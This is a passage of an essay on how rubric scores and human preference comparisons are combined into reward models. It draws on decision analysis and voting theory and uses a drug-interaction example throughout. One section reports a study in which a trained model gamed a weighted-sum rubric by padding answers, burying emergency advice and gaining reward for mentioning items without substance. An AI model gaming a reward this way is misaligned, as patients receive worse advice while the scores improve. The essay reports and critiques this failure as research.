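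Now suppose the developer removes all the dangerous responses, so that accuracy runs only from 80 to 100, and rescales this range to run from 0 to 100. A full improvement in accuracy is now worth only a fifth as much, or 20 points, the same as a full improvement in clarity. The correct weights become 25, 50 and 25 percent. Accuracy used to have five times the weight of clarity and now has the same weight, although the pharmacist values both as before.

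Rubric scores can also have unequal ranges for a different reason. Some developers ask a judge, which is a language model, whether a response satisfies a criterion, and score the response by how much more probable "yes" is than "no". If the judge is more confident about some criteria than others, those criteria have more influence on the total. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, using data with known correct verdicts. A judge's score was on average about 22 points higher when a response satisfied the criterion, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

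Fan and colleagues then used the correct verdicts to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same average gap. This usually made the rankings worse. On one data set, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 percent with the raw scores to 70.3 percent. They explain that dividing by a small gap magnifies random errors on criteria that the judge can barely assess. So unequal gaps distort the weights, but they also reduce the influence of unreliable scores. Their test counts the response that satisfies more criteria as better, so it ignores whether some criteria matter more.

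### When clarity makes up for a dangerous error

With equal weights, the polished answer wins because its clarity and completeness outweigh a false claim that could hurt the patient. A developer could raise the weight of accuracy, but at 90 percent, a trivial 5-point advantage in accuracy outweighs a 40-point advantage in both completeness and clarity.

With a minimum score, or a veto like the one in ELECTRE, the developer can reject a response for a dangerous error but not for a trivial one. If every response needs at least 50 for accuracy, the polished answer fails however clear it is. The developer can still use moderate weights to compare the responses that pass.

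*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what can happen without such a rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics. The reward was a weighted sum of a judge's verdicts on each criterion. They then measured the model's coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practicing physicians wrote and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

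| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups that count only if all of them hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on the weighted sum wrote answers four times as long. In one answer, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

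Requiring whole groups of criteria to hold recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But one overall score for the list worked at least as well, even though it has no veto. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from no longer adding up separate scores for each criterion. A language model scored both measures, so we do not know whether physicians would see differences of the same size.

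Other developers have added explicit vetoes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, a response that falls into a listed pitfall loses its credit for the final answer and for the other criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, penalizes only the group of criteria that contains the violated rule.

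Vetoes can make training harder. The model learns by comparing several responses to the same prompt, and if all of them are vetoed, they get the same reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing requirement, and about two thirds of the groups of responses then had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Focal Reward* that a veto and a method based on the lowest criterion score both did worse than weighted sums, averaging about three to five points below the best weighted sum across six benchmarks. However, the only medical benchmark was the standard HealthBench score, the coverage measure that rose in the other experiment while appropriateness fell. It may therefore not detect the errors that a veto prevents.

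### Learning the weights from overall comparisons

Instead of asking for weights, an analyst can infer them from overall choices, such as the family's comparisons of flats. UTA, an MCDA method that Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published in 1982, does this for an additive value function. The analyst looks for a function that satisfies

U(a) ≥ U(b) + ε whenever she prefers a to b

where "she" is the decision-maker and ε is a small positive margin. Each uᵢ consists of straight segments that join at chosen scores and never slope downward. The worst possible option gets a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. All of these conditions are linear in the unknown values, so a computer can solve the problem by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

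Suppose the pharmacist prefers the plain answer to the polished one. She also compares two equally clear answers and prefers one that is 10 points less accurate but 50 points more complete. If each uᵢ is a single straight line, the weights must satisfy

0.6 w(accuracy) − 0.4 w(completeness) − 0.55 w(clarity) ≥ ε

−0.1 w(accuracy) + 0.5 w(completeness) ≥ ε

The solution with the largest margin gives accuracy 56 percent of the weight, completeness 44 percent and clarity nothing. But weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent also reproduce both of her choices. Under the second set of weights, but not the first, 30 more points of clarity are worth 10 fewer points of accuracy. She never answered whether she would accept that trade. Robust ordinal regression, a later method, keeps all the functions that fit her choices instead of picking one.

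A reward model can use named attributes in a similar way. Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between pairs of peer reviews, with each review's score a weighted sum of nine measures. Some weights came out negative, which they considered unreasonable, so they required all weights to be positive. UTA has the same constraint, but there the decision-maker has agreed beforehand which direction is better on each criterion.

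After rescaling, METEOR had a weight of 8.67, and the next highest weight, for suggestions and solutions, was 0.16. The 54 to 1 ratio exaggerates METEOR's importance, because METEOR peaked at about 0.1 during training, while the trained model scored about 0.46 for suggestions. METEOR could therefore add at most about 0.87 to the total and suggestions about 0.07, a ratio of about 12 to 1. METEOR still dominates, even though it is the measure for which a perfect score is undesirable. The researchers also trained a model with equal weights and found its reviews more substantive.

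Multi-attribute reward models apply the same idea to general chat. In HelpSteer, a data set that Nvidia released in 2023, raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. More complexity or verbosity is not inherently better or worse, so these two are descriptions more than criteria in the MCDA sense. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts many such scores and uses a small additional network, trained on overall comparisons, to set their weights for each prompt. Accuracy can therefore count for more in medical advice than in a poem, but for any one prompt the model still adds up the weighted scores.

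### Criteria that interact

When no additive function fits the decision-maker's choices, Hüllermeier and Słowiński say she can change some of her answers, accept a function that reproduces them with some error, or use a model in which criteria interact.

The Choquet integral is one such model. It gives a weight to every combination of criteria as well as to each criterion alone. Suppose accuracy alone has a weight of 0.4, completeness alone has 0.1, and the two together have 1. To score a response, we multiply its lower score by the weight of the pair, and the remainder of its higher score by the weight of that criterion alone. If we ignore clarity, the plain answer scores

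50 × 1 + (90 − 50) × 0.4 = 66

and the polished answer scores

30 × 1 + (90 − 30) × 0.1 = 36

With equal weights in an ordinary sum, they would have scored 70 and 60. The Choquet integral widens the gap because completeness adds little without accuracy. It still cannot penalize extra detail, because raising a criterion's score never lowers the total. It also requires all criteria to be on a common scale, and 10 criteria require setting 1,022 weights.

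Liu and colleagues avoid the common scale by starting with an additive function and adding bonuses and penalties for pairs of criteria. They combine the constraints so that the number of constraints doesn't grow with the number of examples, which makes the method practical for large data sets. They report that, in tests on nine public data sets, the method compared favorably with a Choquet model and an additive method related to UTA.

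*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a more direct approach for rubrics. It records how the criteria depend on each other and adjusts their scores to match. A developer could use this to withhold credit for a detailed dosing schedule if the drug is unsafe. But someone has to identify the dependencies first, and they may differ for every prompt.

### Asking which criterion matters more

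The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, gets weights by comparing the criteria themselves. Suppose the pharmacist says that accuracy is three times as important as completeness, and completeness twice as important as clarity. To be consistent, she should also say that accuracy is six times as important as clarity, which would give weights of 67, 22 and 11 percent. If she says four times instead, no weights match all three answers.

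AHP puts her answers in a matrix A, in which aᵢⱼ is how many times more important criterion i is than criterion j. The weights w solve

A w = λ w

where λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. Here they come to about 62, 24 and 14 percent. With K criteria, λ equals K if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. AHP measures the inconsistency by (λ − K)/(K − 1) and compares it with the average for random answers. By convention, the analyst asks the decision-maker to reconsider if the ratio is above 0.1. In this example it is under 0.02.

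One objection is that the question about importance leaves out ranges. The pharmacist has to imagine some difference in accuracy and some difference in clarity, and the analyst does not know which differences she has in mind.

Another objection is rank reversal, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated in 1983. In the original version of AHP, an option's score on each criterion is its share of the total for all options. Suppose accuracy and clarity have equal weights, response A is four times as accurate as B, and B is three times as clear as A. A then wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If we add a paraphrase of A with the same qualities, it takes a large share of the accuracy total, so A's lead in accuracy shrinks more than B's lead in clarity. B now wins by 0.356 to 0.322, although neither A nor B has changed. A later version of AHP divides by the best score on each criterion instead of the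 total, which prevents this particular reversal.

Yang and colleagues adapted AHP for rubrics, with a language model, GPT-4.1, making the comparisons instead of a person. For each pair of criteria, GPT-4.1 picks the one that is more important for the prompt. They run each comparison twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and count the pair as equal if the answers disagree. The preferred criterion gets a fixed ratio, so GPT-4.1 doesn't have to estimate how many times more important it is. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, they give GPT-4.1 its earlier answers and reasons and have it compare all the pairs again.

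Yang and colleagues tested the weights on pairs of responses with known preference labels, checking how often the preferred response got the higher rubric score. They compared their method with equal weights and seven other ways of setting weights. In five of these, a language model weighs all the criteria at once. The other two, MAPLE and RRD-WU, derive weights from pairwise comparisons or from the verdicts on the criteria.

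| Benchmark | Equal weights | Best of the seven other methods | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 80.5% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 75.6% | 76.2% |

Yang and colleagues report a gain of up to 5.79 percent over equal weights, a relative figure that corresponds to 4.2 percentage points. Their method beats the best alternative on each benchmark by 0.2 to 1.3 points. They chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have helped their method, although they report that the results were not very sensitive to the ratio.

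The criteria are yes-or-no questions, so the range problem is less serious than in ordinary AHP. But "the response is factually correct" can fail because of a misspelled name or a lethal dose, with the same weight in both cases. The method also does not fully correct for overlap. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways and another equally important requirement once, GPT-4.1 should rate all four criteria as equally important, and the repeated requirement would then get three quarters of the weight. RRD-WU, the strongest alternative overall, reduces the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated.

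The weights come from GPT-4.1's answers to the AHP questions, so they reflect its ratings of what matters rather than a person's priorities. Human preferences enter only through the benchmark labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in a field such as healthcare, and suggest adding comparisons from experts.

Some methods called AHP do not ask anyone how important each criterion is. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives more weight to criteria whose scores differ more between two groups of texts, such as product reviews with many helpful votes and reviews with few. These weights show which criteria distinguish the groups, but a criterion on which almost all texts do well could get a low weight even if failing it would be disastrous.

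### Moving weight during training

Huang and colleagues set weights for yet another purpose. They argue that models soon learn to satisfy easy criteria such as fluency, and that a fixed sum keeps rewarding these while harder ones lag behind. Their method, Focal Reward, estimates how well the better current responses satisfy each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1. If P is this estimate and w the original weight, the new weight is proportional to

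w · (1 − P + c)²

where c is a small constant. Suppose clarity and accuracy start with equal weights, and the current responses score 0.9 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. Ignoring c, the new weights are about 4 and 96 percent.

The researchers tested three language models on six benchmarks. Focal Reward beat every fixed method in all 18 combinations, but only if we count the better of its two versions each time. Its average lead over the best fixed method was 1.4 to 2.5 points. When the researchers froze the new weights at the start of training, one model's average on the general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with equal weights. Continually updating the weights therefore seems to matter.

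In MCDA, a criterion's weight expresses how much the decision-maker values an improvement on it, regardless of how well the current options meet it. Focal Reward's weights, however, partly reflect what the model has yet to learn. Huang and colleagues present it as a strength that two different sets of starting weights became very similar during training. But if one of those sets had expressed a pharmacist's priorities, training would have overridden much of it. An unimportant formatting rule that is hard to follow could get more weight than a medical requirement that the model usually satisfies.

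### Whether criterion scores are more reliable

Splitting a judgment into criteria should help if people or models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes objective conditions such as format or length, which a language model can check with near certainty, from qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which are harder to judge. Fan and colleagues' data show that narrow questions are not always easy. Their judge said "yes" about 71 percentage points more often when a response satisfied a criterion than when it did not, compared with 100 points for a perfect judge. This difference in the judge's answers varied widely between criteria.

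Human raters can also let one quality affect their scores for another, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did with irrelevance and factual errors. This makes a rater's scoring errors correlated across criteria, which limits the benefit of averaging. If a rater's scoring errors on three criteria are independent and equally large, averaging the three scores reduces the random error by 42 percent. If the scoring errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging reduces the random error by only 11 percent.

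Separate scores can be useful even when they are no more reliable than an overall choice. Clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' data sometimes preferred responses they had rated unsafe. A developer who has both judgments can see the conflict and reject a response they would have rewarded based on the overall choice alone.

### What a list written in advance leaves out

The family choosing a flat can visit one, notice that it smells of damp, and add a criterion. A developer needs a rubric for every prompt and usually writes it, or has a language model write it, before seeing the responses that training will produce. Suppose the criteria for the warfarin question are that the response warns against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk and suggests an alternative. A response could meet all three and also tell the man to stop taking warfarin. No criterion covers that mistake, although a pharmacist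 comparing two responses would notice it immediately.

Training makes such gaps more serious, because the model learns to exploit them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test slightly raised the reward, because none of the criteria forbade it. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in all four fields tested: medicine, science, dialogue and writing.

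They also had two language models compare answers from before and after training without a rubric. In medicine, one preferred the untrained model's answers in about two thirds of the pairs, and the other preferred them in nearly all. In writing, both preferred the trained model's answers almost every time. The researchers do not know why writing improved, but suggest that the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

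A developer can use overall comparisons to look for missing criteria. If a rubric is complete, raters should have no consistent preference between two responses that satisfy the same criteria. If they keep choosing one, the developer can ask what they noticed and add it to the rubric.

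## One decision-maker or many raters

If the family disagree about how much a quiet street is worth, they can discuss it and agree on an answer. They will live in the flat, so that answer is the right input for the analyst's model. A developer's raters never meet, and none of them decides how the chatbot should behave. When 60 percent choose one response and 40 percent choose the other, the developer has to decide what the split means, because the fitting method treats the data the same way whatever the raters disagree about.

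### Whose preference the score represents

Raters may disagree because they make mistakes about a question that has a right answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, connect the usual fitting method to a tradition that assumes such an answer exists. The assumption suits a question such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Hiring more raters then reduces the error in their combined judgment, provided that they do not all miss the same false claim.

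Raters may also want different things without anyone being mistaken. Some patients like a short warning, and others want to know the reason for it. The score is then a compromise between their preferences, and adding raters only makes the estimate of the split more precise. The score also depends on who the raters are. If 60 percent of raters but only 30 percent of patients like short warnings, short warnings will score higher however many raters the developer hires.

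Whitfill and Slocum offer a third interpretation, in which the preference belongs to the developer. They say they therefore don't face the problem of aggregating preferences across people. The raters are hired judges who apply the developer's standard, much as a company might pay an engineer to score machines. If raters disagree, some of them have misapplied the standard, so the developer should write clearer instructions or check raters' judgments against its own on the same answers. The majority's judgment isn't necessarily correct, since most raters could misunderstand what the developer wants.

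This is a fair description of who makes the decisions, but differing preferences are still a problem. A developer who wants to please its users has to decide what to do when they disagree. Raters may also follow their own tastes, and Whitfill and Slocum's raters named prices they themselves would pay. A single choice about the warfarin question can combine a medical fact, a taste for brevity, and the developer's policy on sending people to a pharmacist.

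### A majority winner with the lower score

Suppose the chatbot has three correct answers to the warfarin question. Answer A is a one-line warning, B is the same warning with a short explanation, and C is a long explanation that ends with the warning. Sixty percent of raters like brevity and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 percent want an explanation and rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others, and each answer's Borda score, which is the sum of its shares.

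| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by majority vote, but B has a higher Borda score than A. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, B also gets a higher Bradley-Terry score than A. The best fit places B 0.30 above A and A 1.24 above C. It predicts that 58 percent of raters will choose B over A, although only 40 percent do.

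B leads because of the comparisons with C, which nobody ranks first. Without those comparisons, A would lead B by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A would also lead if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

Whether B's lead is a mistake depends on what the score is supposed to represent. If the raters are trying to judge the same quality, B's unanimous wins over C are useful evidence that B is good. If the raters have different tastes, B is a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. But A is the better choice for a developer who wants to give most people what they prefer, or whose own policy is to keep safety warnings short.

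### Why the fit counts wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. If raters compare all pairs equally often and each response can have any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score. This is because the best fit predicts exactly as many total wins for each response as it actually had. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have won more often.

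Their theorem covers more than differences between people. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions she was following. Fitting the reward model combines all of these by counting wins.

A response's Borda score is also an average of percentiles. We find the share of all responses that each rater ranks below it, then average these shares across raters. Only rank counts, so a rater who would be badly hurt by a low-ranked response has no more influence than one who finds it slightly dull.

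Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college. Suppose these users make up 80 percent of the total and each lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants, while the other 20 percent each gain 50. Including the information raises average value by 9.2 units, but 80 percent of users prefer answers without it, so a reward model trained on all users' comparisons learns to score those answers higher.

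Comparisons cannot always show which response has the highest average value. In the example with three answers, suppose the people who like brevity value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the others value B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. The average is 6 for A and 9.4 for B. Now suppose the first group values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the second values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 8. The averages are now 9.2 for A and 4.6 for B, although no rater's ranking has changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. This problem arises between people judging responses to a single prompt, whereas Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerned one developer's trade-offs between prompts.

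The fit does recover the right order if each person's departure from the average value of a response is drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. Tastes rarely meet this condition, since someone who likes one short answer will probably like other short answers too. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that weighting people by the strength of their preferences has its own risk, because it gives the most influence to those with the most extreme views.

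Borda scoring can also reward dishonesty. If just over a third of the raters who like brevity pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall below 1.2 and A would come first. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategic voting less of a concern when there are very many possible responses and the result is a score instead of a winner. Paid raters also have little reason to care which answer strangers receive, though users who know their votes will train a product they depend on have more reason to vote strategically.

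### Rules from voting theory

Social choice theorists, who study how groups make decisions, judge voting methods by the axioms they satisfy. Ge and colleagues apply two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority votes on all pairs form a ranking, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the scores follow it.

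The Bradley-Terry fit to the three warfarin answers violates the majority axiom because its ranking differs from the majority ranking of A, B, C. It satisfies Pareto optimality because it places B above C. A Bradley-Terry fit always does so when each response has its own score, every rater has a complete ranking and all pairs are equally common. If everyone prefers B to C, then anyone who prefers C to some other response also prefers B to that response, so B must have more wins than C.

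Ge and colleagues show that even Pareto optimality can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of a text's features. This is a simplified picture of a reward model that keeps its representation of the text fixed and learns only the last layer. In their counterexample, each response has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Compared with response C, response A has 2 more units of detail and 1 more of warmth, and B has 1 more of each. Suppose three quarters of raters value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. The rest dislike detail and ignore warmth, so they rank the responses C, B, A.

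Every pair then splits 75 to 25, and the best fit spaces the three responses evenly, which requires a weight of about 0.76 on detail and zero on warmth. We then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of C has 0.01 less detail than C and 0.02 more warmth. Everyone prefers this copy to C, because most raters gain more from the added warmth than they lose from the missing detail, and the others prefer less detail. But the fit still puts nearly all its weight on detail, so it scores the copy below C.

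Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the fit to someone spending a limited budget. Most of the budget goes to comparisons that are common or involve large differences, because they contribute more to the loss. The fitted reward can therefore contradict a preference that everyone shares if the difference is tiny. They prove that this problem can persist with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. For weighted sums, they restore Pareto optimality under idealized conditions, in which comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and all the differences are the same size, but majority consistency can still fail under those conditions.

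These proofs use a few carefully placed points, so they do not show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that a large group of raters is unlikely to be unanimous about anything. They find the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide the comparisons. A violation would then mean that a less helpful and more harmful response gets a higher reward.

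Ge and colleagues designed a rule for weighted sums that satisfies both axioms. It builds on the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each response beats by majority vote, and adds the constraint that the result must respect unanimous preferences. The constraint is necessary because, as they also prove, no rule for weighted sums can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only majority votes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another algorithm for weighted sums and reports that it violates the two axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry fit.

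### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works as well as it does, despite breaking such basic rules, because the usual practice is to collect only one label per pair. They prove that if exactly one rater judges each pair, and each response has its own score, the fit satisfies majority consistency and gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others. With a single label, every vote is unanimous, so counting wins is the same as counting majorities.

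But in this theorem, one person counts as the majority. Suppose the developer shows each pair of warfarin answers to a different rater, chosen at random. A has a 60 percent chance of winning against B and the same chance against C, while B always beats C. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. B comes first 40 percent of the time, and in the remaining 24 percent the labels form a cycle and all three tie. So a fit that follows the labels every time is more likely to put B first than A, even though most people prefer A to either alternative.

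If one rater judges all three pairs, the fit reproduces her ranking, and A comes first 60 percent of the time. InstructGPT's raters worked roughly this way, each ranking four to nine responses to a prompt. But a reward model also learns from similar texts across many prompts, so it may pool different people's labels even when each pair has only one label. That would bring back the counting of wins that the theorem avoids.

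Xiao and colleagues call the protection "largely incidental" because it comes from the cost of hiring more raters. When a developer has several labels for each pair, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair, then fitting scores to the results. This implements the Copeland rule, so in the example A comes first, with two majority wins to B's one. The method suits a developer who wants majority rule, but not when most raters overlook the same false claim.

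Majority rule also gives no answer when the votes form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that, under a probabilistic model of preferences with just three raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A cycle among poor responses does little harm, but any cycle rules out a complete majority ranking, so such a ranking may seldom exist when there are many responses.

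### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Voters in an election have a fixed list of candidates and can usually rank all of them. Dai and Fleisig point out that a rater sees a small sample from an endless set of prompts and responses, and most responses are never rated. The raters may not represent the people affected. A reward model also has to score responses that did not exist when the ratings were collected, whereas an election result covers only the candidates who stood.

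Some axioms still apply after this change if they are reworded. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity to cover unseen responses and the whole population that raters come from, and to allow differences below a small margin to be ignored. Other axioms are no longer needed. For example, a rule against ties matters when someone has to take office, but two responses can have equal scores without causing trouble.

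Dai and Fleisig also propose borrowing distortion, which measures how much value a group loses in the worst case because a voting rule uses only rankings. In the second set of values for the warfarin answers, choosing B gives an average value of 4.6, while A would have given 9.2. For RLHF, they suggest considering the worst case over biases in the ratings, or over how much people care about different features. For example, someone may prefer both longer answers and answers without stereotypes but care far more about avoiding stereotypes.

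More broadly, they advise choosing axioms to fit the decision. Majority consistency is a sensible requirement for the length of an answer if the developer wants to satisfy most users, but it would be strange to require it for the dose of a drug.

### What anonymous comparisons hide

Anonymous comparisons can make it impossible for a developer to identify groups of raters with different tastes. Suppose half of the raters rank three essays A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so the two populations produce identical data. Yet B is the natural compromise in the first population and A in the second.

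Raheja and Pochhi state the general result that when raters differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. They credit this result to Qin and colleagues, but the paper they cite, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, is by Chidambaram and colleagues. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same work and also concludes that developers need richer feedback than a single binary choice.

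Full rankings would separate the two populations of essay raters, because nobody in the first puts B at the top. Recording who gave each answer would also separate them, because raters who prefer A to B always prefer B to C in the first population and C to B in the second. The claim that rankings are necessary therefore applies only when the developer cannot link one person's answers.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no method that minimizes an average loss can reliably estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because each one lacks that information.

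Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what a developer can learn about a single pair. As with the three groups of raters who each chose the short warning 75 percent of the time, forced anonymous choices reveal only the overall split. A button for abstaining shows how many people have no preference. Asking the same people again shows how much of the disagreement lasts, through a simple formula:

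(disagreement between two raters) − (disagreement of one rater with herself) = τ / 2

Here τ is the variance between raters in their average answer, counting one response as +1 and the other as −1. When answers are evenly split, two random raters disagree 50 percent of the time. If a rater asked twice contradicts herself 9.5 percent of the time, τ is 0.81. Two equal camps with opposite preferences would produce the same value if raters chose their camp's preferred response 95 percent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data that matched their assumptions. Real raters may remember their first answer, which would make disagreement between raters look more stable than it is.

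Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues reach a more hopeful result in MCDA in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026). They question two people at once and receive both answers without knowing who gave which. In one example, an electric car costs €30,000 and can travel 200 kilometers on a charge. Asked what price would make a car with a range of 400 kilometers equally attractive, one person says €34,000 and the other €43,000. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite series of such questions can recover both people's value functions.

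The value functions consist of straight segments, as in UTA, and the analyst knows where they join. A question within one segment of each criterion reveals two exchange rates, one for each person, but not which belongs to whom. A question that spans neighboring segments depends on the rates in both, so its answers show which rates belong to the same person. Repeating this along every criterion gives two complete functions.

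The method succeeds because each answer is an exact number, both people answer every question, and the analyst knows that there are two people and which criteria they use. In RLHF, a rater gives one noisy bit about a pair of long texts, and the developer does not know how many types of rater exist. So the method's success does not conflict with the negative results. The comparison suggests that a developer could ask raters for more than one bit per answer and give everyone the same questions.

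### What agreement rates can show

Raters of generated text often disagree, and an average agreement rate, such as the 63 percent in Bansal and colleagues' study, gives little information about how disagreement is distributed across pairs. If two random raters agree on 68 percent of pairs, every pair might split raters 80 to 20, or raters might be unanimous on 36 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A single score could match up to 80 percent of individual choices in the first case, but no more than 68 percent in the second. Reporting the split for each pair would distinguish these cases, but it requires several raters per pair.

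For the three warfarin answers, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches 67 percent of individual choices and the majority ranking matches 73 percent, the most any single ranking can match. Separate rankings for the two groups would match every choice, so the remaining errors come from using one score for everybody.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

One response is to keep a single reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each text. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a data set in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

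| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from judging each response by the bottom 1 percent of its predicted range, which penalizes answers that one set of raters would strongly dislike. The model that used the average of the range did worse than the ordinary one. Using the bottom 1 percent is a cautious rule for harmful requests, but it could also penalize any essay with a controversial opinion. Because this data set records which instructions each rater followed, a developer could instead train two reward models and combine them openly. Predicting a range is more useful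 when no such record exists.

A mixture model assumes that there are a few types of rater and fits a score for each type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes versions that use expectation-maximization. This method estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, refits each type's score using those probabilities as weights, and repeats. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer brevity, 40 percent prefer explanations, and each rater follows her preference 90 percent of the time. A rater who chooses the shorter answer on two pairs where the types disagree is 99 percent likely to be in the first group. If the types disagree on only one pair in ten, a rater has to compare about 20 pairs to encounter two of these. The developer must also choose the number of types, and one type could consist of raters who do not check facts.

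A personal reward model fits a score to one user's choices. This comes closest to utility elicitation, because the person who states the preferences also receives the advice. But the model needs choices from every user, and the man taking warfarin may ask only one question. A developer could start from a shared score and adjust it to the man's choices, which would help match the length and tone he prefers. If he prefers to hear that ibuprofen is safe, the same adjustment would make the advice more dangerous.

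The developer can instead train a few models with different weights on named criteria and let users choose between them. Suppose users' ideal weights on brevity are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a user's loss is the square of the distance between her ideal weight and the model's. With k evenly spaced models, the average loss is 1/(12k²) if everyone picks the nearest one. Compared with a single compromise model, two models reduce the average loss by 75 percent and three reduce it by 89 percent. Covering all the combinations of many criteria would take far more models. Users also have to know which model suits them, although they can try two and compare.

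Xiao and colleagues consider preference matching, another way to respect a minority. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, the chatbot writes A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time. This preserves variety, but the chatbot chooses its answer without regard to who is asking. Only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent of people, would get the answer they prefer, compared with 60 percent if it always wrote A. If users could choose between a brief model and an explanatory one, everyone could get the answer they prefer. Both models would still need the same warning about bleeding, because the warning is not a matter of taste.

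## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who knew which pairs two types of rater judge differently could identify a rater's type with two of those pairs instead of about 20 ordinary ones. Decision analysts try to choose questions this way because the people they advise get tired. They consider a question worth asking only if some answer could improve the decision.

### Two questions about three flats

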